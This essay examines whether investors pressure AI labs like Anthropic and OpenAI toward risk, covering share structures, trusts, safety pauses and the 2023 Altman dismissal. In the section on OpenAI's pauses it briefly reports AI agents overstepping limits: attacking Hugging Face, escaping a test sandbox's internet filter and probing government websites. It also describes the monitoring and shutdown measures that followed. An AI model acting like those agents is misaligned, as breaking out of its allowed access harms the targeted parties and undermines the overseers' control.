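Investors bought a record amount of stock at the listing even though they knew about the dispute. The appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude less than two months earlier. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told buyers the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

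This is good evidence that the refusal didn't ruin anyone, but it doesn't show that the refusal cost nothing, because the shares might have sold for more without the dispute. If the dispute had lowered the price by a tenth, the February investors would still have made an enormous profit, and nobody could have detected the loss.

Investors also avoided the worst losses because Judge Lin paused the ban about a month after Trump and Hegseth announced it, before most contractors would have had to stop using Claude. The government's interest in Anthropic's products helped too. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it. The episode therefore doesn't show what Lightspeed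 or Amazon would have done if Anthropic had lost several billion dollars of sales. They might have stayed patient, or they might have pressed much harder for Amodei to sign or for someone else to run the company.

Anthropic has also turned away customers on principle with little controversy. In his February statement, Amodei said the company had given up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The figure is Anthropic's own, and Amodei gave it while defending the company's patriotism, without saying what period it covered. If it is right, Anthropic gave up more revenue from these firms than the Pentagon contract could have paid.

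None of the March articles mentions an investor complaining about Anthropic's refusal of Chinese customers. Investors may have agreed with the policy, or may have thought the lost revenue too small to matter at a company growing so quickly. The American government was very unlikely to punish Anthropic for the policy, and Anthropic was already lobbying for tighter limits on selling chips to China. The Pentagon contract was worth less, but refusing the Pentagon's terms alarmed investors because the Pentagon could retaliate against the rest of Anthropic's business.

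## Have labs held back risky products, and did investors play a part?

Holding back a whole model can cost a lab much more than turning away a customer. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised its sales by 10%, each month of delay would cost roughly $570 million, nearly three times the most the Pentagon contract could have paid over two years.

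Labs have delayed or restricted several products and training runs. No investor is publicly known to have asked for any of these delays or tried to prevent one, though some may have done so in private.

### The Claude that Anthropic didn't release

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. As it explained a year later in *Core Views on AI Safety*, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off the AI boom. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023, saying it was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use.

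Nobody knows how much Anthropic lost by delaying Claude's release. With about 40 people, the company might never have made Claude as successful as ChatGPT, but it gave up the chance to release it first.

This case fits the argument for mission-aligned investors better than any other. Anthropic's best-known backers included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and it had just received plenty of cash from FTX. A venture capitalist on the board would at least have asked why a finished product had not been released. But there is no evidence that the backers had any say in the decision, and the founders might have made the same choice with different investors.

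It is also unclear why the delay ended when it did, though competition and the need for funding probably both mattered. ChatGPT had already started the race that Anthropic was trying not to start, which weakened the case for waiting. Anthropic also needed new investors because FTX had collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, and investors are easier to find with a product.

Google similarly showed off a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 without opening it to the general public, then announced Bard, a rival to ChatGPT, in February 2023. Google's founders controlled most of the votes, so outside shareholders couldn't have forced the change. But when Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day, Reuters reported. Shareholders seem to have worried more that Google was falling behind than that it had released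 Bard too early.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It gave around fifty organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything comparable. It also promised up to $100 million of free use.

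The lost sales are hard to estimate, because Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated its computing needs. A shortage would have reduced the sales Anthropic lost by holding the model back, but it wouldn't mean that the safety reasons were insincere.

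Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the limited release, which they could do without losing money because they have no financial stake in the company. But they reportedly encouraged it rather than vetoing a wider release, and there is no sign that Anthropic's executives wanted a wider release and had to back down.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all investors in Anthropic, took part in Project Glasswing. The restriction gave these strategic investors early use of a powerful tool that most of their competitors couldn't get, so they had a reason to favor it other than a willingness to give up profit. Financial investors don't seem to have minded either, since they bought new shares in May at more than double February's valuation. The restriction was also good publicity for Anthropic because it presented the company's model as too dangerous to sell.

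### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold after that.

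OpenAI had a second reason for caution because it had concluded on 7 August that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify them. It estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI wouldn't bill customers for this. That leaves its shareholders to bear the cost, though none is known to have complained.

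The August pause didn't keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, about five weeks after the warning about its abilities. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand was so strong that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI may well have made the model safer in those five weeks, but it interrupted its research for much longer than it delayed the launch, if it delayed the launch at all.

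The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that an agent in a sealed test environment had found a gap in the internet filtering and reached an outside chatbot. An automatic alarm went off within 15 minutes. OpenAI abandoned that training run for good. ChatGPT and its paid services for developers kept working, so the company lost research time but not current sales.

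On 28 September OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions.

Much of the pressure to slow down came from OpenAI's current and former staff. Siddiqui mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, lawmakers wanted the labs to slow down, but President Trump said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI announced its second pause hours after admitting that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites,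 and it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump.

Investors don't appear in any of these accounts, but they had reasons to want either outcome. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported in June that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Another break-in or losing ground to Anthropic could have hurt the listing.

OpenAI has since made stopping a more routine part of its work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It now trains models without internet access and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

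### Anthropic's weaker promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If it couldn't have them ready before a model reached the next level of danger, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise applied regardless of what other labs did.

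On 24 February 2026, the same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry standard if others don't. It now publishes safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments, and reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

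Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could neither rule out danger nor prove it, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The second was that American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had called its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

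Competition is behind much of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

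Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on what its rivals are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
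| Every rival with such a model, or close to one, clearly has strong safeguards | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

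The last situation is the dangerous one, and it seems the most likely because several labs are so close together. Anthropic clarified in April that it might pause even when no specific promise required it to, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke a commitment. Some now expect that its safety work will never interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic can reply that it had always described the policy as open to revision, and that a promise it expected to break would have protected nobody. But a lab makes such a promise in advance because it expects to be tempted later, and Anthropic gave this one up before it faced the hardest choices.

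Anthropic doesn't mention investors among its reasons for the change. Investors, who had just put $30 billion into the company, had reason to welcome it, because a lab that might have to stop training while its rivals continued was a riskier investment. But nobody has reported that any of them asked for it. Under the current policy, the board must consult the trust before approving changes. If Anthropic did so in February, trustees with no financial stake heard the case for the new version, and it still went ahead. That makes competition a more convincing explanation than shareholder pressure, although the founders who proposed the change were also large shareholders.

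### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

In the disclosures required for its listing, Anthropic said it had postponed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its models better against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned that safety measures might slow it down compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, and that its directors' duty to consider the public could lower the value of its shares.

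These warnings that Anthropic might give up profit don't commit it to doing so. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mills reports that Anthropic also told investors its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly" than the safety measures meant to control them. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. He expects Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but not to slow down alone.

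Some investment professionals treat caution as a financial cost. Before the listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* advised buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. SAN predicted "brutal quarterly earnings calls" if OpenAI released something better while Anthropic waited. But Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks by early December, so it hasn't yet had to explain a costly delay to public shareholders.

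### Why patient investors aren't enough

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before any launch, a lab's board should ask its finance chief how a 90-day delay would affect the company. Anthropic could easily afford one. If it earned nothing for 90 days and kept spending at its third-quarter rate, it would use up about $17.5 billion, or 7% of the cash and credit it had after the listing. A real delay would cost far less, since customers would still be paying for the older models.

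Patient investors can fund a lab while it holds back a product, but they can't make its customers wait, so the lab can lose business without any shareholder complaining. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Something like this may have happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that people disliked and to how impressive Astra was.

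A lab that falls behind may also find it hard to catch up. If two labs improve at the same speed, one that stops for three months stays three months behind. If better models also speed up research, the gap grows. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI is already using AI this way, even though its chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down. For this reason, even investors who back Anthropic for the sake of safety could oppose a long pause.

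However, labs may exaggerate the danger of short pauses. The Next Web reported that OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks in August, while Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. OpenAI still gained ground on Anthropic that quarter. The delays might hurt OpenAI's later models, and Astra was nearly ready when the pause began, but the episode is evidence against the idea that a lab can never pause on its own.

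Longer pauses probably need an agreement. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui notes that getting them to agree could be hard. OpenAI has also called for international rules on when development should slow or stop. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

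Investors could in principle help by owning shares in several labs. If a cautious lab loses $1 billion of business to a rival, an investor who owns 5% of both has much less reason to object, because the gain on one holding roughly offsets the loss on the other. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and index funds may do the same if OpenAI lists too. But no such investor is known to have asked the labs to slow down together.

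## Can trusts and share classes protect a mission better than sympathetic investors?

Anthropic could pick its investors in 2021, but since November 2026 anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy its shares. Instead of relying on these shareholders' goodwill, the company has limited their power by dividing its stock into five classes. The two most powerful shares carry no right to profit.

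### Five classes of share

The classes below come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
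| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the directors that the trust doesn't choose and decides most other shareholder questions. The founders can't use their 50.1% to pick the trust's directors, and the trust has no say in the general vote.

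Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock can't dilute the founders' share. A co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the group votes. If the co-founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears if their holding company has fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days.

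Until then, Anthropic warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A deadlock among the founders is one of the few occasions when they could. In that case, the shares held by Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, might influence the result.

Class N shares keep the largest outside holders from voting at all. Zinner reports that suppliers including Nvidia and Broadcom also received Class N shares when they bought stock in November. The shares generally turn into Class A if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, but the buyer's votes come out of the same 49.9%.

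Even charities don't always vote their own shares. Rijo found two agreements among the filing's exhibits that irrevocably give charitable shareholders' votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. These charities can't use their votes against him, even though a charity might seem an ideal mission-aligned investor.

### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Before the listing, the trust elected four directors, common shareholders two, and investors with voting preferred stock one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's charter. The investors' director was Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist.

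The general vote now fills all three seats that don't belong to the trust, so the founders decide who gets them and investors have lost the only seat they could fill by themselves. The trust kept its four seats, but Zinner notes that one of those appointments needs additional approval, so the trust may be able to fill only three by itself.

The trust's appointees haven't always held a majority of the board. One resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. If the two groups had disagreed that summer, his side would have won unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter.

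Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before they appoint anyone, they have to notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to object to, but not veto, a trustee who might one day have to stand up to them.

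### Who decides on a controversial contract

Suppose a government offers Anthropic a lucrative contract to put its model, Claude, into autonomous weapons. The executives decide whether to sign, and the board can overrule or replace them, but the trustees don't get a vote. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

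Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, seems to contradict this by reporting that the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts are probably right in a sense. As loops explains, Anthropic has to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then try to prevent the transfer through the directors it elects.

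If the executives refuse the weapons contract, the refusal stands even if shareholders are furious. Amazon and Google have no votes on the matter, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. An investor could sell their shares, but that wouldn't take any money out of the company.

The structure protects a decision to refuse a contract much better than it helps trustees stop one that the executives want to sign. The trustees can give advice, but Amodei is free to ignore it. They can lobby the directors they elected, but those directors don't have to obey them. As a last resort, they can replace those directors and hope that the new ones vote four to three against the contract. Trustees probably wouldn't do this over a single deal, and Anthropic might have signed it before they found willing directors.

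### Who can remove the trust

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first, outsiders didn't know how large that majority had to be.

In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that changing the provisions on the trust in the company's charter required a stockholder vote above a set threshold and the approval of at least 75% of the directors. From November 2025, one way to meet that threshold was with 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four would have had to agree.

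By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Rijo reports that Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its filing later that month.

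Since the listing, the power to override the trust has rested with insiders. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders can do it if the employees join them. The employees presumably vote through their Class E shares, which they lose if they go to work for a rival. Outside shareholders could hardly override the trust without the founders, who hold most of the general vote. Lichtenberg's statement that the trust's share has no expiry date is consistent with this, since a power with no expiry date can still be revoked.

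Profit-minded investors now look very unlikely to abolish the trust, which critics used to worry about. But the trust is also supposed to be a check on the founders, and the rule protects it less well against them. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, the founders could ask employees, who often own a lot of stock, to help them take away the trust's powers. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of safety and might take the trust's side if they thought the founders had abandoned it, but nobody could count on that.

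Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the rules about the company's public benefit purpose, so only the law would then protect the mission.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects and the company's stated purpose, but it doesn't rank the three. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

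Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference that being a public benefit corporation makes. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have given weight to other concerns, Gadinis says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The same reasoning applies to directors who turn down a weapons contract.

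Shareholders could sue directors who accepted one, but Delaware's statute requires them to hold at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. At Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so very few holders could have sued alone. At the offering price in November, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The listing left outside shareholders with almost no say in electing directors, but it made suing them far easier.

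A worried early backer, a pension fund, or a hedge fund that thinks the directors care too little about profit could now bring such a suit. Any of them would probably lose, because Delaware law gives directors wide discretion, but the suit might still embarrass the company or expose internal documents. Anthropic must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its public benefit.

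People without shares can't sue, and Anthropic acknowledges that public benefit status lets directors consider other people's interests without making them accountable to those people. The trust is meant to fill this gap, but the public can't enforce its terms either. Only the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough can do that.

There is little precedent, because the other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software firm Veeva, are far smaller and don't make products that their founders say could kill people. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

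### Does the trust have real power?

AI safety writers have argued about this since 2023. Many of their early complaints were about secrecy, because outsiders couldn't judge a trust that stockholders might be able to cancel on undisclosed terms. Large shareholders' right to enforce the trust probably doesn't let them control it, although one critic suspected it did. Someone independent of the company told the critic that such a right is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the trust's own rules.

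Other critics pointed to how little the trust did. In 2024 the trust took months to replace two trustees who had left, and it was slow to fill a board seat it controlled. The 2026 board vacancy lasted at least four months, although the trust needed that seat for its majority.

Anthropic's staff have replied that the trustees regularly receive reports on what the company is doing, so they don't rely on the news to learn of problems. At least one critic welcomed this but didn't think it was enough. Trustees who learn of a safety failure still need directors willing to dismiss the people responsible, and the critic doubted that Anthropic's board would do so.

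Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Anthropic says it intends the trust to include people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. At the listing, the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government. The fifth seat was empty. The directors the trust has elected include a co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

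Bernanke and Shah are probably good at telling whether a chief executive is being honest with them. But to judge whether a new model is dangerous, they would depend heavily on experts, and most of the people who know Anthropic's models best work for Anthropic.

The trustees have some influence. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Mythos model. But there is no publicly known case of the trust making Anthropic's management do something it opposed. Either the trustees are too weak to try or they have mostly agreed with Amodei, and an outsider couldn't tell which unless they seriously disagreed with him.

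### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI tried limiting how much its investors could earn. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit's directors, an arrangement Fortune (2026) blames for later trouble. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any excess would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also warned investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

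OpenAI's cap on investor returns did less to reduce return pressure than it might seem. Somebody who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, or 100 times the investment. Until they reached that limit, they gained as much from each extra dollar of growth as they would have without a cap. Even at the best venture funds, the big winners return almost 70 times the investment on average, so a fund could have made that much from OpenAI without reaching the cap.

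A similar cap, at 100 times the original investment, would have made a large difference in an extreme case like Anthropic. Its earliest shares have returned around 350 times what they cost, so more than two-thirds of that money would have gone to charity. Once their shares had risen a hundredfold, the early investors would have had nothing further to gain from growth. Even an investor with no interest in the mission would then have had no financial reason to oppose a refusal, as long as it didn't bring their return back below the cap.

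Microsoft invested $1 billion that same year despite the warning about donations, just as investors bought shares at Anthropic's listing despite the warnings in its prospectus.

By 2025 OpenAI needed far more money, and its new investors wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese company SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, which would have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. This is about as clear an example of return pressure as there is at a frontier lab, though SoftBank was investing largely on its own account. SoftBank didn't need votes or a board seat to apply that pressure. The investors were pushing for a change that OpenAI's leaders already wanted.

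In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps in exchange for a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The foundation probably gained from this trade if OpenAI does moderately well. But the old claim would have been worth most if OpenAI became richer than any company in history, perhaps by automating much of the world's work, which is also when the public would have the most reason to want a share.

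The foundation's formal powers look stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. It appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. As a condition of not opposing the restructuring, Delaware's attorney general required the directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. Because the foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to enforce its duties. No public official has a similar power to enforce Anthropic's duties.

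In practice the foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also has a huge financial stake in OpenAI's growth, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in Anthropic. This makes it awkward for the foundation to serve as a mission guardian (a person or body with the power to put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes), because it is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

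OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, but it had not sold shares to the public by early December 2026. Its public shareholders will have no cap on their returns.

### Founder control without a trust

Elon Musk's lab xAI has nothing like a trust or a foundation to restrain him. It belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and Musk controls SpaceX. The company's other investors would have no easy way to make him accept a military contract he thought was wrong, or to stop him from signing one they thought was wrong.

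When a founder controls a company, its mission is whatever the founder currently believes. In 2023 Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he founded xAI the same year. xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, but dropped that status in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta through shares with extra votes.

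Anthropic's founders have much smaller stakes than most founders with such power. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company before the listing, one of the smallest holdings of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. If refusing a contract cut Anthropic's value by $4 billion, someone with a 2% stake would lose $80 million. A holder who gave four-fifths of that stake to charity, as the co-founders have pledged to do, would personally lose $16 million.

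This separation of votes from money probably makes it easier for the founders to turn work down. It doesn't remove other motives, such as wanting to beat OpenAI or believing that Anthropic has to stay in front to make AI safe. Either could lead a sincere founder to take a contract or release a model that the company's original backers would have opposed.

### Where investors still matter

Anthropic had to ask its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before it listed, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new share then took effect, so enough of them must have agreed to give up most of their influence. At OpenAI, investors had used a funding round to push the company to remove a limit on their profits. In both cases, investors' wishes, or what they would accept, mattered most when the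 company was changing its rules.

Anthropic's investors may have given up their votes simply because the company was growing so fast that they expected to get rich anyway, rather than because of its mission. According to figures in Lichtenberg's article, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class have also done better than comparable stocks in their first three years.

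Such rules hold even against shareholders who care nothing about the mission, which sympathetic investors could never guarantee. But they restrain friendly investors too, because Class A shares can't outvote the founders' one share, however many an investor buys. If the founders lost interest in safety, Tallinn would be as powerless to stop them as any small shareholder. Public shareholders can read the founders' letter in the prospectus, where the promises include keeping advertising out of Claude and being willing to move more slowly for safety. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that seven founders and a few trustees now decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on, and that the only other oversight comes from governments.

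When fewer than three founders remain, their extra votes will end and Class A holders will elect the three directors that the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace every director at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. Mission-aligned investors could then help elect three of the seven directors, but only if they hadn't sold their voting shares to fund their philanthropy.

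## What happened when people charged with a mission overrode investors?

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly overruled its management, so evidence about what happens when people charged with a mission use their powers has to come from other companies. Two boards that said they were protecting their company's mission failed to get what they wanted. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two years earlier, the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had defied the company's owner, Unilever, over sales in Israel.

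### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, who also sat on the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley of the research institute RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The remaining director, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

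Investors had no say in Altman's dismissal. Microsoft owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm but learned of the decision only moments beforehand, according to the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI but privately pressed for Altman's return. The venture firm Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty couldn't be to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission."

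On 19 November the board named a new interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had put in charge when it dismissed Altman. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

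### Who had leverage

Microsoft's power came from its ability to hire OpenAI's staff all at once and put them to work on computers it already owned, with technology it already had a licence to use. Its shares gave it no control over the board. Without Microsoft's offer, employees could still have found jobs easily, but they would have scattered among rival companies.

The employees also had money at stake, in shares that they could usually sell only when OpenAI arranged a sale to an investor. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Thrive completed a purchase three months later at a valuation of $80 billion. Shares worth $1 million at the previous year's price were worth about $2.8 million at the new one, and might have been worth nothing if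 OpenAI had collapsed.

OpenAI's directors did not answer to shareholders, but nearly all of the company's employees were in effect shareholders. An investor who withdraws from a share sale frightens employees, who can then leave and take the company's expertise with them. Employees' shares can therefore put a board under pressure to deliver returns even when investors have no formal power over it.

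This explanation is partly guesswork. Some employees may have signed because they admired Altman, because their colleagues were signing, or because the board had told them so little.

### What the 2026 trial added

Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission went to trial in spring 2026. Musk lost, but several of the people involved in the dismissal testified about it under oath.

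Courthouse News reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he never got a clear explanation from the board and called its conduct "amateur city". He feared that OpenAI's employees would leave en masse. He tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer said Nadella had been instrumental in the reinstatement and in choosing the new board. Microsoft was a defendant, so Nadella had reason to play down its influence. But he may not have needed to demand anything, because the job offers put the board under enormous pressure whatever he intended.

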